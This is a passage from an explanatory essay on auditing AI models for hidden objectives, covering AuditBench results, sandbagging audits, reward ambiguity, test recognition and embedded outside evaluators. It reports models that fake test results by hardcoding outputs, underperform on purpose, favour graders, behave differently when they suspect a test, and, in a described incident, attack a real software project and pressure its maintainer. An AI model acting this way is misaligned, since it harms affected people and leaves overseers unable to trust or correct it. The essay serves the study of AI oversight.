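Tools that use the model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they lowered it by almost four percentage points, and across all 56 models the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. One tool, which altered the model's calculations to make it more honest, led models to admit to faults they didn't have.

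This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that inside access was key to winning its game, because the two experiments used different models and the *AuditBench* agent could not search training data. But the evidence for current interpretability tools is mixed. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that auditing agents have not clearly benefited from activation oracles, which are AI models that describe another model's internal activity in words. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results on planted behaviours can vary with the training method and may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

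One of the planted behaviours was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally, so ordinary users could have pooled thousands of conversations without seeing it. The chat-only agent rarely found it, and none of the tools that use the model's internals helped. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and it found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

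### False alarms and concealment

*AuditBench* does not measure false alarms, because every model had something to find and the agent always made ten guesses. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two benign models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent correctly identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. Someone who knew there were three saboteurs among the five would have picked the right ones by luck one time in ten. However, two benign models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well, since an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still have cleared both a quarter of the time.

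In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors had to identify which of ten models were deliberately performing below their ability. The underperforming models had not been trained to conceal this, but Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify them. Users of Claude Fable 5 would have faced a similar difficulty. The experiment had only one team of auditors, so it does not establish a general detection rate.

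### Why behaviour does not determine an objective

Even unlimited conversations might not reveal an objective, because different objectives can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a shopping assistant always recommends one of two products. An observer knows how well each product suits the customer, on a scale of 0 to 10, and how much commission it pays.

| Purchase | Product A | Product B | Recommendation |
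|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | Suits 9, pays £4 | Suits 6, pays £2 | A |
| Headphones | Suits 8, pays £12 | Suits 5, pays £7 | A |
| Suitcase | Suits 7, pays £15 | Suits 4, pays £9 | A |
| Printer | Suits 9, pays £5 | Suits 5, pays £11 | Not yet seen |

An assistant that served the customer and one that maximised commission would both have made the first three recommendations. A million more purchases like these would not help an observer tell the two objectives apart, but the printer recommendation would. If the assistant recommends printer A, the observer can rule out that it always maximises commission, though it might still do so whenever the customer is unlikely to return the product.

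Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, study this problem mathematically. They typically assume that a system chooses the actions that earn it the highest total reward. If every action earns zero reward, all actions are equally good, so any behaviour fits that reward. Doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best.

A less obvious kind of ambiguity comes from adding rewards that cancel out. Let R(s, s′) be the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′, and let Φ assign any number to each situation. Now define a second reward:

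R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a sequence of moves, the Φ of each intermediate situation appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the first and last remain:

total under R′ = total under R + Φ(end) − Φ(start)

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for reaching a customer and loses one point for every street it uses. Let Φ be 4 at a certain crossroads and zero everywhere else. The second reward then gives the robot 4 extra points for arriving at the crossroads and takes them away when it leaves. Every route from the depot to the customer has the same total under both rewards, so the robot chooses the same route, and an observer can't tell from its routes which reward it received.

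*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which ambiguities remain when a reward is inferred from several kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between sequences of actions. Several rewards often fit the data equally well, even when the data are infinite. The paper also analyses how this ambiguity affects later uses of the inferred reward. Confusing the robot's two rewards would do no harm when planning its deliveries, but confusing the customer's interest with commission would matter when a customer wants a printer.

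Observers can narrow the candidate objectives by assuming, for example, that the system is good at pursuing its objective. If that assumption is wrong, they may infer the wrong objective. An assistant that can't judge printers might recommend printer B even if commission plays no part in its choices.

New situations in which the candidate objectives would lead to different choices provide better evidence. Chatbot users can create such situations, though Uber drivers could not. If each situation rules out half of the remaining candidates, ten are enough to reduce 1,000 candidates to one, provided the true objective was among the original 1,000.

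Deciding which behaviours to test for is often the hard part. Some of the *AuditBench* models faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. An interpretability tool gave the auditing agents a useful clue by pointing to competitive programming problems, but they asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. In theory, a developer can also plant a trigger that no practical amount of outside testing would find.

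### Whether models recognise tests

A model may recognise an artificial situation as a test and behave differently. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this among the reasons testing a finished model from outside is insufficient. In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the same collaboration showed that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progresses. An assistant that aimed to please graders might recommend the right printer in every test, and so get the same results as an assistant that served customers.

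It can be hard to tell whether a model believes its situation is real, as an incident at UK AISI in July 2026 shows. During a cybersecurity evaluation, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the researchers did not yet know how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

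In October, UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, which replayed the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Yet when researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. The model's answers about an attack therefore did not predict whether it would carry one out. Asking a chatbot about its aims or principles may be an equally poor way for users to learn how it will act.

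Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. Their conduct may have improved, or they may have become better at recognising tests.

A model's statements about whether it is in a test are also unreliable. Anthropic describes another incident in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly said it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

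Ordinary users have an advantage here because their requests usually don't look like tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary conversations but in only 0.1% of conversations it classifies as tests. It would take about 300 ordinary conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once, compared with about 3,000 recognisable tests.

But users must also recognise the misbehaviour when they see it, and most participants in the book experiment did not notice the persuasion. To find out what caused the misbehaviour, users would have to repeat the request, changing one detail at a time, and a long series of near-identical requests starts to look like a test. Users have an advantage over outside testers, but not over the company that runs the model, which can search everyone's ordinary conversations.

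### Evaluators inside the companies

People inside a company can look up some facts that outsiders have to infer, such as the role of users' ratings in GPT-4o's training. They can also study a model before its release. According to Apollo Research, some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before the public sees it.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had begun receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. METR publishes its results, and Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto them. Anthropic said it could not publish all the relevant information because some would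 help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. Apollo Research is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine, among other things, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert attempts to control them. Outsiders can hardly investigate that question without knowing what the training rewarded. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which its staff will review how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

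The assessors at OpenAI each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research also negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least learn what Apollo's staff could not examine.

Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the arrangement falls short of the promise.

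METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much evidence redactions can remove, although it examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research rather than what a model was pursuing. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them, saying it was confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain even after seeing all of it.
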